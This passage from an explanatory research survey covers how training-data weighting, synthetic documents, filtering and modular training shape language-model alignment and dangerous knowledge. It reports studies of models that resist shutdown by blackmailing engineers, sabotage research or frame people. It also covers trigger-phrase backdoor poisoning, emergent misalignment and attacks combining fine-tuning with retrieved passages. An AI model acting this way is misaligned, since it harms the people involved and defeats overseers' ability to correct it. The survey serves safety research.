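The researchers also trained models with the synthetic documents added only late in training. In one version, 500 million tokens of these documents made up 1% of midtraining. In another, the same amount made up half of an extra billion-token stage after midtraining. All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of two passes over about 2 million conversations and a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the rates after post-training for the scenarios with matching documents, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation).

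| Documents added to unfiltered data | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned | Extra final stage | 1% | 15% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned | Extra final stage | 74% | 46% |

Before post-training, late documents had the larger effect in both directions, even though there were only a tenth as many of them. This result is better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the unfiltered model provides, since a rate of 74% can't come from guessing. After post-training, the model that had seen aligned documents throughout did best, but the model given the extra final stage scored within two points of it with a small fraction of the training. A developer can add such a stage to an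 existing model instead of training a new one.

Post-training made the models trained on aligned documents somewhat worse. The researchers blame the safety examples in their post-training data, which taught models to refuse harmful requests and had little to do with deception or seeking power. A system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered the rate to 9% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout, compared with 34% for the unfiltered one.

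Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout had a misalignment rate of 27% after post-training, lower than the 35% of the model with no added documents. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. That can't be a general rule, because the models given the same kind of documents late ended at 45% and 46%. The first model's rate had also dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents in its data had not changed. The researchers could not explain this drop, and because they ran each condition only once, they could not rule out chance.

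Other work on timing has found mixed results. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the data the same and started safety measures, such as rephrasing harmful text, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models under ordinary text generation. Starting at the beginning was better when the developers also steered the model toward safe text as it wrote.

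The improvement in *Alignment Pretraining* did last through further harmless training. After another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the models' misalignment rates were about the same as just after post-training. The average score on seven standard tests fell modestly, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model with aligned documents throughout lost the most, including 11 points each on tests of everyday physical reasoning and school science. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of these drops is ordinary variation.

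The documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all four became broadly misaligned. For example, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and then fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

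A follow-up, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), describes a partial defence. Midtraining introduces an invented token, and later fine-tuning ties the bad behaviour to it. The models then give less risky advice under an ordinary prompt, but putting the token in the system prompt makes them about as misaligned as models without the defence.

### Tests further from the documents

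The scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* are simple, and the misaligned option is usually obvious. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose it less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size to those in the experiment, chose it 15% of the time without a system prompt, close to the 13% for the best model with aligned documents added to unfiltered data. The researchers reused much of OLMo 3's post-training but left out its final reinforcement learning. Ordinary training may therefore reach a similar score on this test without special documents, although OLMo 3 also differed in its pretraining data.

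The held-out scenarios are also a weaker check than they appear, because the same model wrote them in the same two-choice format and on the same themes of deception, shutdown and power. The paper's small error bars come from rewording the questions, so they do not measure how much results might vary between training runs.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on more realistic tasks. The company trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of its small reasoning models, on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. It trained a second copy on misaligned documents and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through exercises in mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training.

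On the original two-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than before. That order did not hold on seven chat tests, which ranged from following OpenAI's rules to the temptation to blackmail someone. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of these tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a set of morally difficult questions. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. The three models' average scores on agentic tasks did not differ significantly.

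A possible reason, according to OpenAI, is that reading about alignment in any form makes a model more familiar with the subject, so it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. If so, the topic of the documents mattered more than how the AI systems in them behaved. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, and that the documents may have made the models better at noticing when they are being tested.

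### Reasons as well as actions

In May 2026, Anthropic reported better results with a different kind of text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes an attempt to correct misaligned behavior in the company's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action in 22% of these tests on average.

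In their first attempt, the researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained on about 10,000 of these, or 30 million tokens. The misalignment rate fell only to 15%.

They then had the model answer under extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI systems and to act openly within society's rules. They removed the instructions before training and again kept only the good outcomes. The model's actions were no better than before, but it now explained them by reasoning about its ethical obligations. In many of the earlier transcripts, it had simply passed over the chance to misbehave. Training on the new transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

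A weighting scheme based on what the model did would have missed this improvement, because the model resisted temptation in every transcript in both sets and all of them would have received the same weight. Selecting transcripts by the scores of Anthropic's own preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, worked even less well than selecting them by outcome. The researchers think these scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations.

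Their best dataset was less like the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. Training on just 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the improved test-like transcripts, with a misalignment rate of about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, where the gains from the test-like transcripts had carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

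Most of the value of the advice came from editing. Claude wrote each dilemma, revised it and drafted an answer. It then reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution. The misalignment rate was 2% without the revision of the dilemmas and 19% without the final rewrite of the answers, which was hardly better than with no extra training.

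Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents, before any chat training. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. Together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. (The starting rate is higher than in the earlier experiments because these models had only brief, generic chat training.) Many of the stories showed an AI system handling ordinary difficult conversations well, by setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism, and described its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

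That seems to contradict the poor results of fiction in *Alignment Pretraining*, but the stories were quite different. A novel with an AI companion mostly shows what the companion does, while Anthropic's stories also describe why the AI system acts as it does. Anthropic's models were also more capable, and may have been better able to apply a lesson from an everyday conversation to a more serious situation. Anthropic's researchers don't know which features of their stories are necessary, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might work.

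The advantage of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, which improved the models further. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, which may explain why its result seems to be the opposite. Neither experiment shows whether the effect of good documents would survive rewards that favour bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating.

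Anthropic's evidence has other limitations. The company tested its own models with its own methods, and says that other developers may get different results. Models trained on the documents also answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own, which suggests that they had learned about the character without fully adopting it.

### Two percent of contradictory examples

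Some developers publish a model spec, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Model spec midtraining trains a model on synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tunes the model on examples of the behaviour. Examples can't cover every situation, so the documents are supposed to determine how the model generalises from the examples to new situations. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda followed this approach with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026). They found that the chat fine-tuning instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples.

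Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, investigated when documents of this kind fail. They used open models with 12 billion to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. In their main task, the model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who choose crews by skill and by how little work they have had, following a charter that never mentions price. Another describes dispatchers who maximise profit.

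After midtraining, every model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the most profitable one. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two crews differed. The largest model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and the most profitable crew 92% of the time after training on documents about profit. The examples were the same in both cases, so the documents determined how the model interpreted them.

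The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher put profit ahead of the charter. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, 164 examples that favoured the charter reduced profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

This result is less surprising given that both motives lead to the same answer in the other 8,028 examples. Those examples give the model no reason to prefer one motive, however much weight they have. The 164 contradictory examples have 2% of the weight but supply all the evidence from fine-tuning about which motive is right. No check on the weights would reveal this, because every example has a weight of 1 and Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 8,192, the full number of examples.

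Talking to the model would not reveal it either, because the model still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before the change. But the model now abandoned the charter more often when following it was more expensive.

The documents only partly taught rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised correct use of the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. In a second task, with rules for an imaginary "Python 4" language, models followed the rules missing from the fine-tuning examples less often after fine-tuning than before.

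The effect also depended on the training method. In a model with 26 billion parameters, documents about the charter raised charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when fine-tuning used ambiguous examples. When the model learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and most of its choices favoured profit. A version that reasoned in writing often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, before choosing the profitable crew anyway.

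Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and choosing crews for imaginary ships is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. They also expect large AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they copied. Still, the weakness they found is likely to matter in practice, because real fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples from many sources, and it would be hard to guarantee that fewer than 2% of them reward the wrong motive.

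### Documents about animals

Most of this work concerns values that developers also reinforce in post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals partly because ordinary post-training includes little about it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a few thousand synthetic documents. The documents treated animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, without telling the reader to care about animals. Most resembled reports from research institutes or policy bodies.

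The researchers tested the model with 26 questions on subjects such as farming and city planning, and another language model judged the answers. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for one trained on a similar number of questions and answers about animals. But the documents were much longer, providing 5.12 million tokens about compassion compared with 0.19 million in the questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are the better format.

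The advantage faded quickly in further training on unrelated instructions.

| Ordinary training examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The later examples contained no arguments against compassion for animals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, the effect of the documents persisted through billions of tokens of post-training. One difference is that Llama had already learned to act as an assistant before it was trained on the animal documents, while the models in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on their documents first. Another is that even the smallest version of the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment used about a hundred times as much text. Nobody has yet varied the order of training and the amount of text separately.

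The model also became more compassionate toward people than a model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. Documents that presented compassion as a trait of AI assistants worked better than documents about animal welfare alone.

Which model wrote the documents also seemed to matter. With identical instructions, documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that some models write better training data. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge, and it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

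### Equal weights and unequal effects

The first section showed that weights can't help when the data contain no good examples, and have to be extreme when good examples are rare. Web text about AI is close to this situation. *Alignment Pretraining* reports only rare instances of AI systems described as aligned among the documents collected to check its blocklist. Giving those texts 1% of all training would have required enormous weights, or far more repetition than a model can use. Writing 7.5 million new documents gave the subject the same share with each document at a weight of 1.

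Even with equal weights, the documents are not independent, because about 2,800 of them describe each scenario and a handful of language models wrote them all. If documents about the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1 on some trait, then by the formula for clusters in the previous section, 2,815 of them are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The whole collection is then equivalent to roughly 27,000 independent documents instead of 7.5 million. That is still a large sample, but a flaw that runs through all the scenarios, such as an AI system that always defers to whoever is giving it orders, would not average out.

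The number of documents and their weights also do not predict the effect. Suppose a model reproduces the mix of AI behaviour in the relevant text, and 45% of this text is initially misaligned. Lowering the share to 9% then requires adding four aligned documents for every existing one. Adding that many misaligned documents instead should raise the share to 89%. The experiment added equal amounts of both kinds at the same weight, but the misaligned documents raised the rate only to 51%.

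Timing made just as large a difference. Before post-training, the misalignment rate was 6% when half a billion tokens of aligned documents were spread through midtraining and 1% when they were concentrated in a final stage. The tilting formula does not include the order of the data, because it describes a model that has finished learning from all of it. Recent data has more influence on real models, so a document's position in the training schedule can matter as much as its weight.

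The Anthropic results show a different kind of limit, in that reweighting can't improve the examples themselves. The answers in the weaker advice dataset, which didn't get the final rewrite, lacked the reasoning that step added. Giving that dataset a weight of 30 would only make the model learn those poorer answers more thoroughly. Survey weights are limited in the same way, since they can correct who is in a sample but not a misleading question that everyone in it answered.

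Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems shifts much of a developer's work from choosing weights to writing text and checking how it affects the model's results on tests unlike the training data.

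## Removing or downweighting harmful text

Developers can also give harmful text less weight in training. How much a given weight reduces the text's effect depends on the rest of the data. In the shutdown scenario, a weight of 0.1 on the 60 continuations in which the AI system resists reduces their total to 6, against 40 for the aligned ones. Under the tilting formula, the share of resistance then falls from 60% to 13%. If only one continuation in 100 showed resistance, the same weight would lower its share about tenfold, to 0.1%. But if every document about a subject were harmful, the weight would cancel out of the formula, and an ideal model would learn the subject just as well as before.

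Dangerous technical knowledge is close to that last case, because harmless documents rarely give a different answer to the same technical question. Downweighting text that contains such knowledge changes what an ideal model learns only if the weight is exactly zero, which means filtering the text out.

### Filtering out knowledge of biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering as a safeguard for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected, science-heavy text. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats, and removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

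The filter removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later ones. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the second stage and cleared nearly half of them. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that all models trained on the same number of tokens. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter increased total compute by less than 1%.

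The main test used four-option multiple-choice questions about the biology behind such threats. Always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
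|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with classifier review in the second stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The filtered models did little better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but scored about ten points above guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because general biology knowledge and test-taking habits are enough to rule out some wrong answers.

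The filtered models also resisted retraining for far longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but they expect that collecting suitable text would be harder, since the papers and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to assemble.

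Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could still be dangerous. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using such passages. But no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a passage in the prompt. Training the models on documents full of false biology gave no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the threat questions.

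Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both gaps grew with model size.

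### When a document's share hardly matters

Harmful text can keep its effect even when it makes up a smaller share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and roughly the same small number of planted documents was enough at every size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Anthropic, which took part in the study, stresses that it covered only simple triggers and low-stakes misbehaviour.

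The tilting formula helps explain this. The trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the data, so the planted documents supply every continuation of it, however much clean text is added. Whether the model learns the pattern depends on how many examples it sees. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The experiment varied the number of planted documents and the amount of clean text around them, and the results show that a document's share of the data is a poor guide to its effect. Every document had a weight of 1, so the results don't show what a lower loss weight would do.

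### A tenth of the weight or a tenth of the documents

Giving every harmful document a weight of 0.1 produces the same training loss, on average, as deleting a random 90% of them, but there are three reasons to expect the resulting models to differ.

Deleting a random 90% of the documents can remove a fact completely. If only one document states the fact, it has a 10% chance of remaining. With ten documents the chance is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. Giving every document a weight of 0.1 instead keeps every fact in the data and only slows down learning.

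Deletion also reduces the number of training steps that include harmful text, while lowering the text's weight does not. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on planted text before it learns the behaviour.

Common training algorithms such as Adam divide each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If a parameter's gradients come almost entirely from harmful documents, downweighting all of those documents tenfold barely changes its updates.

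To compare downweighting with deletion directly, researchers could plant a harmless trigger in twice as many documents as a model normally needs to learn it. One group of models would train on all of these documents at a weight of 0.1, and another on a random tenth of them at full weight. One control group would train on all of them at full weight, and another on none. The models given a random tenth should not learn the trigger, because they see only a fifth of the documents normally needed. If the models trained at a weight of 0.1 don't learn it either, downweighting works about as well as deletion; otherwise, it is the weaker safeguard.

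The same design could use invented facts that appear in one, ten or fifty documents. Each condition would need several training runs and several random choices of which documents to keep, followed by fine-tuning to see whether the behaviour comes back. Neither Souly and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues ran this comparison.

### What classifiers miss and what they wrongly remove

In practice, every filter misses some harmful documents, and these keep their full weight. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a labelled test set. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 410 million documents in their web data were harmful, a filter that catches 98% would leave about 8,000 harmful documents. Collecting more web text would raise that number even if the filter stayed as accurate. The missed documents also tend to be the ones least like the examples the developer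 labelled.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how a filter's misses affect training by trying to keep a small model from learning Spanish. They trained it on children's stories in English and Spanish and let a varying share of the Spanish stories past the filter. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few got through.

Unwanted material can also appear in harmless documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases on English pages. When their token and document filters reduced medical ability equally, the token filter preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology.

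A classifier that does well on test documents may still fail on real ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of an Anthropic model. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Of the classifiers the researchers had compared on documents written by language models, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Yet when they added it as a second check on real data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

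A filter that catches nearly all harmful text usually removes a lot of harmless text too. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list flagged 8.4% of the web documents, but the classifier rated only 0.94% of all the web documents as more likely harmful than not. By that measure, about eight in nine of the flagged documents were probably harmless.

Filters for toxic language can make these errors more often on text by or about particular groups. Members of a group may describe themselves with words that also appear in insults, and a classifier may mistake a dialect for abuse. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies of cultural bias in such filters, including one titled *Detoxifying language models risks marginalizing minority voices*.

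Suppose a group writes 2% of the documents, and the filter wrongly removes 40% of the group's documents but only 5% of everyone else's. The group's share falls to 1.3%. Giving its remaining documents a weight of about 1.6 would restore the 2%, but those are the documents that avoid the flagged words, so the weighted data would still underrepresent what the group says using those words.

### The case for keeping some harmful text

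Even a perfect filter might not be desirable. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. These posts made up as much as 25% of the data. They then tried to make each model less toxic using methods including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

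| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which lets steering reduce it with less effect on the model's other behavior. Strong steering made the model trained on toxic text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But with medium steering, its toxicity score of 8.2 was lower than the clean model's under strong steering, and its loss was slightly lower too. Toxicity after steering rose again when toxic text exceeded 10% of the data, and the best share could be quite different for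 a larger model.

*Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini and colleagues also tagged harmful passages, supports a different approach, rewriting harmful text. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the risks or the history. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned the conversations into educational articles.

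| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All pages as found | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With educational articles added | 20.0% |
| With tags on harmful passages, and steering away from them | 8.4% |

These rates come from models that had safety training and then further fine-tuning on school mathematics. Right after the safety training, almost no attacks succeeded against any of the models Maini and colleagues compared. Differences in attack success appeared only after the fine-tuning on mathematics had undone some of the safety training.

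The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% suggests that removing harmful pages can backfire, though the safest pages also cover a narrower range of subjects. The later improvements are weaker evidence for keeping harmful text, because each step also added new examples of good behaviour. These improvements fit the finding from the previous section that adding good documents can do more than removing bad ones.

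O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these models. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They propose that filtering gives lasting protection against knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, but not against propensities, such as a willingness to be abusive. A few examples are enough to bring back an abusive tone but not to supply a long list of technical facts.

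This explanation is plausible and fits most of the evidence, though filtering can still lower a propensity somewhat, as it did for the model in *Alignment Pretraining* that saw little text about AI. It may also explain why Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data. A model can refuse a medical question without knowing the answer, as long as it recognises the subject.

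A compromise is to keep harmful text in the data without training the model to produce it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) did not reward the model for predicting harmful tokens but still trained it to predict the harmless text that follows them. Their models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it. The method suits toxicity better than weapons knowledge, because a model that uses a passage to predict what comes next may also learn some of what the passage says. For that reason, Rathi and Radford also tested replacing the unwanted tokens with a placeholder.

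### What a zero weight leaves out

Filtering training data is like running a survey that leaves out part of the population. Suppose a survey can't reach 5% of the public, and 60% of those people hold a view that only 20% of everyone else holds. The survey result will be 20%, when the true figure is 22%. Reweighting the responses can't reliably correct this, because they don't show how the missing group differs.

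Likewise, multiplying a weight of zero by any number still gives zero. A developer is better off than the pollster, because the deleted text still exists and the model can train on it later. But giving some users a model trained on virology text and others a model trained without it would normally require separate training runs.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to avoid this, developed by AE Studio with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra parameters for each sensitive subject. Training on text about that subject mainly changes its module, and deleting the module removes most of the knowledge. They tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, using models with 800 million parameters. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens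 of general text.

With a module removed, the model did almost as badly on that module's subject as a model that had never trained on text about it. One training run therefore replaced five filtered ones, and the four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. In a separate test, the method worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Modules also reduce the harm from documents that the labelling missed. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM removed more of the sensitive knowledge than filtering did. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text. GRAM trains on it with every module switched on, and most of what the model learns still ends up in the virology module. Shilov and colleagues found a similar advantage with an earlier version of the idea. That version slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

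Anthropic has not used GRAM in its Claude models. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Pushing a model away from text

A negative weight goes further than filtering, because it trains the model to make a text less likely. If the 60 continuations that show resistance each get a weight of −0.1, their total weight is −6, compared with 40 for the aligned ones. By the tilting formula, the share of resistance is then −18%. Since no model can assign a negative probability, training has no equilibrium.

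A negative weight pushes down the probability of unwanted text, and the push gets stronger as the text becomes less likely. This is because the push on each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, just as in ordinary training but in the opposite direction. In unlikelihood training, one of the methods that Korbak and colleagues compared, the push is proportional to p instead, so it weakens as the text becomes less likely.

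| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from a weight of −1 | Push from unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Training with a negative weight keeps changing the model's parameters long after the unwanted text has become improbable, and the model uses the same parameters to produce useful text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues list this kind of training among existing unlearning methods, which they say often damage useful abilities or leave the unwanted knowledge recoverable.

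Developers can stop training early or add a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. One such penalty works like extra training on the original model's own outputs. Suppose that model resists shutdown 60% of the time and its outputs have a weight of 0.2. Adding them raises the total for resistance from −6 to 6 and the aligned total from 40 to 48, so training can settle at 11% resistance. With a weight below 0.1, the total for resistance would still be negative and training would have no stable end point.

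A positive weight of one-twelfth on the continuations that show resistance would also give 11%, without the risk of instability. A negative weight has an advantage mainly where all the text is harmful, as with the planted trigger phrase, because a small positive weight applied to all of it cancels out. The negative weight pushes the model toward whatever else it might have written, but the developer still needs good examples to make sure the alternative is better.

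## Weights learned from a small trusted set

A developer can collect a small set of trusted examples and let an algorithm find the training-data weights that make the model do well on that set, instead of choosing weights by hand or computing them from a score. The trusted set might be a few hundred answers that experts have checked, while the training data contains a hundred thousand unchecked ones. This can produce useful weights that no one would have thought of, but it also copies the trusted set's flaws into the weights.

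### How an example gains weight

The optimisation has two levels. The inner level trains the model on the weighted data, and the outer level changes the weights to lower the model's loss on the trusted set. Training a model to completion for every trial set of weights would take far too much compute, so practical methods alternate between small steps at each level.

Let g_i be the gradient of training example i's loss, v the gradient of the average trusted loss, and α the learning rate. One inner step moves the parameters by −α × Σ w_i g_i. For a small step, the trusted loss then changes by about

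−α × Σ w_i (g_i · v),

where the dot product g_i · v multiplies the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. Raising w_i therefore lowers the trusted loss if a step that helps with example i also helps with the trusted examples.

In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) turned this into a rule. For each batch, their method computes the dot products, sets negative ones to zero because negative weights tend to make training unstable, and divides the rest by their sum. The table applies the rule to a model with two parameters and a trusted gradient of (3, 1).

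| Example's gradient | Dot product with (3, 1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
| (1, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | −5 | 0 |

The effective sample size of these four examples is 1.7.

Ren and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% of the labels wrong. When the wrong labels were random, their method reached 86.9% accuracy with 1,000 trusted images, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training. But random weights reached 86.1% with no trusted images, so most of that gain did not depend on knowing which examples were good. When all the wrong labels were the same class, random weights reached only 69.5%, while the learned weights reached 86.7% with 100 trusted images. Trusted data therefore helped most against systematic errors. Cutting the trusted set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about two points.

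Later methods often keep this loop but learn fewer parameters. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a 2019 method that learns a smooth function that maps an example's loss to its weight, so examples with the same loss get the same weight.

### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

Ivanova and Ablin (2023) proved in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* that, with unlimited data, the ideal solution to the two-level problem is the importance weight. Practical algorithms can end up far from this solution. The algorithm studied in the paper multiplies each example's weight by exp(η × a_i) at every outer step, where η is the outer learning rate and a_i measures how well the example's gradient aligns with the gradient on the trusted set.

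If the model hardly changes between steps, the alignments can stay almost constant, and the weights after k steps are then proportional to exp(kη × a_i). These are the exponential weights of reward-weighted regression, with kη in place of 1/β. If the alignments are normally distributed and η times their standard deviation is 0.1, the effective share of a large dataset is 37% after 10 steps, 1.8% after 20 and 0.012% after 30.

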